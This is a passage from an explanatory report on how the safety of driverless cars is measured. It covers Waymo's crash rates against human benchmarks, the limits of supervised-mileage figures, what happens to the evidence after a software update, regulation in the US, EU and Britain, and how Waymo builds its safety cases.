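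For the 271 million miles, the answer depends on a crash or two:

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |

The count of fatal crashes involving a Waymo is no longer zero. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The crash isn't evidence that the Waymo drove badly, but it belongs in the count because the human figure also includes vehicles that weren't at fault. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish deaths as a separate category.

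### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough to give much firmer results. Waymo's figures to June 2026, per million miles, are:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The Waymo crash counts come from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways, with extra weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed journal paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, describes the method, and anyone can download the data.

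The serious-injury result is based on about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. An exact 95 per cent interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is between 85 and 99 per cent. Luck can't explain a gap that large, and errors in the benchmark are a bigger worry. For instance, Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate by nearly half, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74 per cent.

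To address the reporting problem, Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that 22 per cent would or might have been reported. Counting only these, they found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (ratio 0.32, interval 0.25 to 0.40). The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

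San Francisco shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo's cars at the time drove mostly in the dense city, which Waymo's benchmark adjusts for. The estimated reductions in injury crashes, 76 and 90 per cent, are much closer together than the benchmarks.

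Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent, but three such different methods are unlikely to all be badly wrong in the same direction.

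Some of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars rather than from driving. Nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody in them to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of all US operators' driverless cars with human crashes. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did. That is a good reply, but the injury figures still include the effect of empty cars.

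Jang's method compares the kinds of crashes that happen rather than how often they happen, so it needs no mileage data and can include companies that publish none. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Jang found no sign in the data that driverless cars produced this pattern by braking too abruptly and getting hit more often.

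The same study gives a reason to be careful with written crash reports. The recorded contact points showed 26 crashes in which the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model given the companies' descriptions of those crashes identified only 7. Teoh and colleagues also relied on the descriptions for who hit whom, and companies have an incentive to word them favourably. Jang used the contact points for the rear-end result, so that result is more trustworthy.

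Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the standard set by human drivers "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues partly agree. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a crash rate below that average doesn't by itself make a fleet safe. The average driver is still the right comparison for deciding whether a city is better off with the cars than without them, but not for deciding whether a particular mistake was acceptable.

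A crash record also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone, so a fleet can have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still drive past children getting off a school bus. Waymo linked its school bus fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so the fault didn't affect any figure in the table. The closed freeway lanes don't appear either, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

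### Miles with a driver watching

Tesla publishes the average distance between serious collisions for cars using its supervised system, next to an estimate for ordinary US driving. The cars have covered billions of miles, far more than Waymo's. But the figure measures the network and an attentive driver together. If the network makes a dangerous error at rate e and the driver catches a share s of those errors, the crash rate is

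c = e·(1 − s)

Suppose cars supervised by human drivers crash once in 5 million miles. If the drivers catch 98 per cent of the network's dangerous errors, the network makes one every 100,000 miles. If they catch half, it makes one every 2.5 million miles. The crash record is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it how the car would perform without a driver.

Supervision can also add crashes, because many drivers trust such systems too much, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Drivers choose when to switch the system on and may take over in heavy rain or near a school, which leaves the harder miles out of its record.

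Tesla's driverless miles would be comparable with Waymo's, but there are too few of them. Even if all ten million miles Tesla announced in December were driverless and free of deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, 25 times the rate for human drivers.

### After a software update

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and more than one generation of hardware. Waymo argues for combining them because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and notes that studies of technologies such as automatic emergency braking also group different products. Most of the miles are recent, though. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) gives the total as about 170 million at the end of 2025, so the fleet drove more than a third of its lifetime distance in the following six months.

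That is nearly 4 million miles a week. Over that distance, the fleet would have about 15 injury crashes at the benchmark rate and 3 at Waymo's average so far. If a new version made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the increase would be clear from the crash count within a week or two of the version reaching the whole fleet. A change in the risk of death would take much longer to rule out. The fleet would have to drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is below the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million. That would take eight months at the same pace, and Waymo will probably have replaced the software by then.

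Developers can shorten the wait by counting some of the old miles. Suppose a fleet drove 250 million miles without a death on old versions and 10 million on the new one, and a share w of the old evidence still applies. The upper bound is then

3 / (10 million + w × 250 million)

The bound is 1.2 per 100 million miles if w is 1, 2.2 if w is one half, and 30 if w is zero. The driving record does not determine w, which depends on what changed in the software and how far the effects of the change reach.

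According to Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Waymo reuses data from earlier versions when the data remain relevant, and how much it relies on them can depend on the size of the change. An engineer who has replaced one separate part can at least argue that the others still work as before. Retraining a single network can change every weight, which makes that argument much harder. But earlier evidence can stop applying even to a part that nobody changed, as happened with the old feature involved in Waymo's school bus fault.

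### What regulators ask to see

US federal rules don't require a company to prove that its driving software is safe before using it on public roads. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall when something goes wrong. Companies have had to report crashes since 2021, but IIHS points out that they don't have to report how far their cars drive or whether a person was supervising. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. A government that wants to judge driving software by its results should at least require companies to report mileage.

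The European Union, Britain and Japan apply United Nations vehicle regulations, which require approval before a vehicle can be sold. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The car must have a recorder that logs events such as the system switching on, asking the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. Where appropriate, it also stores the reason for an event, such as a system failure that triggered a takeover request. It doesn't have to record the software's internal reasoning. A broader draft regulation for automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. Under the draft, a manufacturer has to present a safety case, and authorities audit how it manages safety, test the vehicle and monitor the vehicle's performance on the road. Neither text requires a world model that people can read, so a vehicle with an implicit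 one could be approved if the manufacturer's other evidence was convincing.

Supervised systems come under separate rules. In 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised system for use in the Netherlands. EU law allows one country to approve new technology provisionally, and a committee of member states can then extend the approval to the whole Union. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting "behind closed doors" could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on a single national decision. In June, after a crash in the United States, ETSC wrote to EU transport ministers about what it called a gap in European oversight.

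This objection concerns the procedure more than neural networks, since it would apply equally to a car with a perfectly readable planner. It is stronger for a learned system, because outsiders can't make up for missing test results by reading the design. Confidentiality may be reasonable for the network itself, but it is harder to defend for the number of miles driven and the number of times a driver had to intervene.

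Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter benchmark than the average driver. A crash record can't easily show that a car meets this standard, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover or how often they crash. Waymo gives the same reason for not comparing its record with sober, attentive drivers alone. A company has to use simulation to compare its cars with drivers like these.

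### A safety case and its weak points

A safety case starts from a claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For example, a developer might support the claim that a car is acceptably safe around stopped school buses with a written requirement to wait, results from several thousand simulated encounters, an argument that the design ranks the rule about buses above the rule about clearing the road, and the driving record of a fleet that has met real buses. The developer would also show that somebody watches for new incidents and has the authority to stop the service. Each kind of evidence covers some of what the others miss. Simulations can include situations too rare to appear in the driving record, which can in turn expose mistakes in the simulations.

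Waymo uses simulation this way to study deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is better evidence about deaths than 50 million miles of driving without one. But the sample contains only fatal crashes that human drivers caused, so it can't include kinds they never cause, such as one that begins when a car's software misclassifies a row of cones as an open lane.

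Favarò and colleagues list the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it approves new software. They present the criteria as suitable for any design, but some are much harder to meet when nobody can read the model:

| Criteria | What Waymo assesses | Does it help to see inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk | Simulated conflicts against an attentive reference driver; expected crash rates against human ones | Little |
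| Impeded progress; rules of the road; people on foot or on two wheels | Bad stops, violations and close encounters, against set targets | Some |
| High-severity assessment | Whether the tests cover foreseeable dangerous situations, and how often new ones turn up | Some |
| System safety; verification and validation; conservative severity estimates | Which parts could cause harm, whether requirements hold, root causes of bugs | A great deal |
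| Cybersecurity; risk management; field safety | Possible attacks, open problems, monitoring after release | Some |

Each criterion has an owner who reports on it. A committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also sets how many miles the cars may drive, in which cities, and how fast the software reaches the fleet. A separate team writes the safety case and looks for flaws in the process.

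All of these people work for Waymo. The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can see what the company measures but not what result would have stopped a release. No criterion takes formal precedence over the others, and the final judgement is qualitative. The software with the school bus fault presumably went through this process in August 2025, and the checks missed the fault.

A developer with an implicit model can meet the first group of criteria almost as well as anyone else, because testing in a simulator only requires observing what the car does. Finding root causes is harder. Suppose a test car passes a row of parked vans too fast. If the car has a separate map of hidden areas, an engineer can check whether the map was wrong or the planner failed to use it, then write a requirement for the faulty part and test it directly. With an implicit model, the engineer can show that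 the next version slows down in 3,000 similar scenes. That may be good enough for vans, but the safety case then needs another argument for hedges, bus shelters and anything else that could hide a child.
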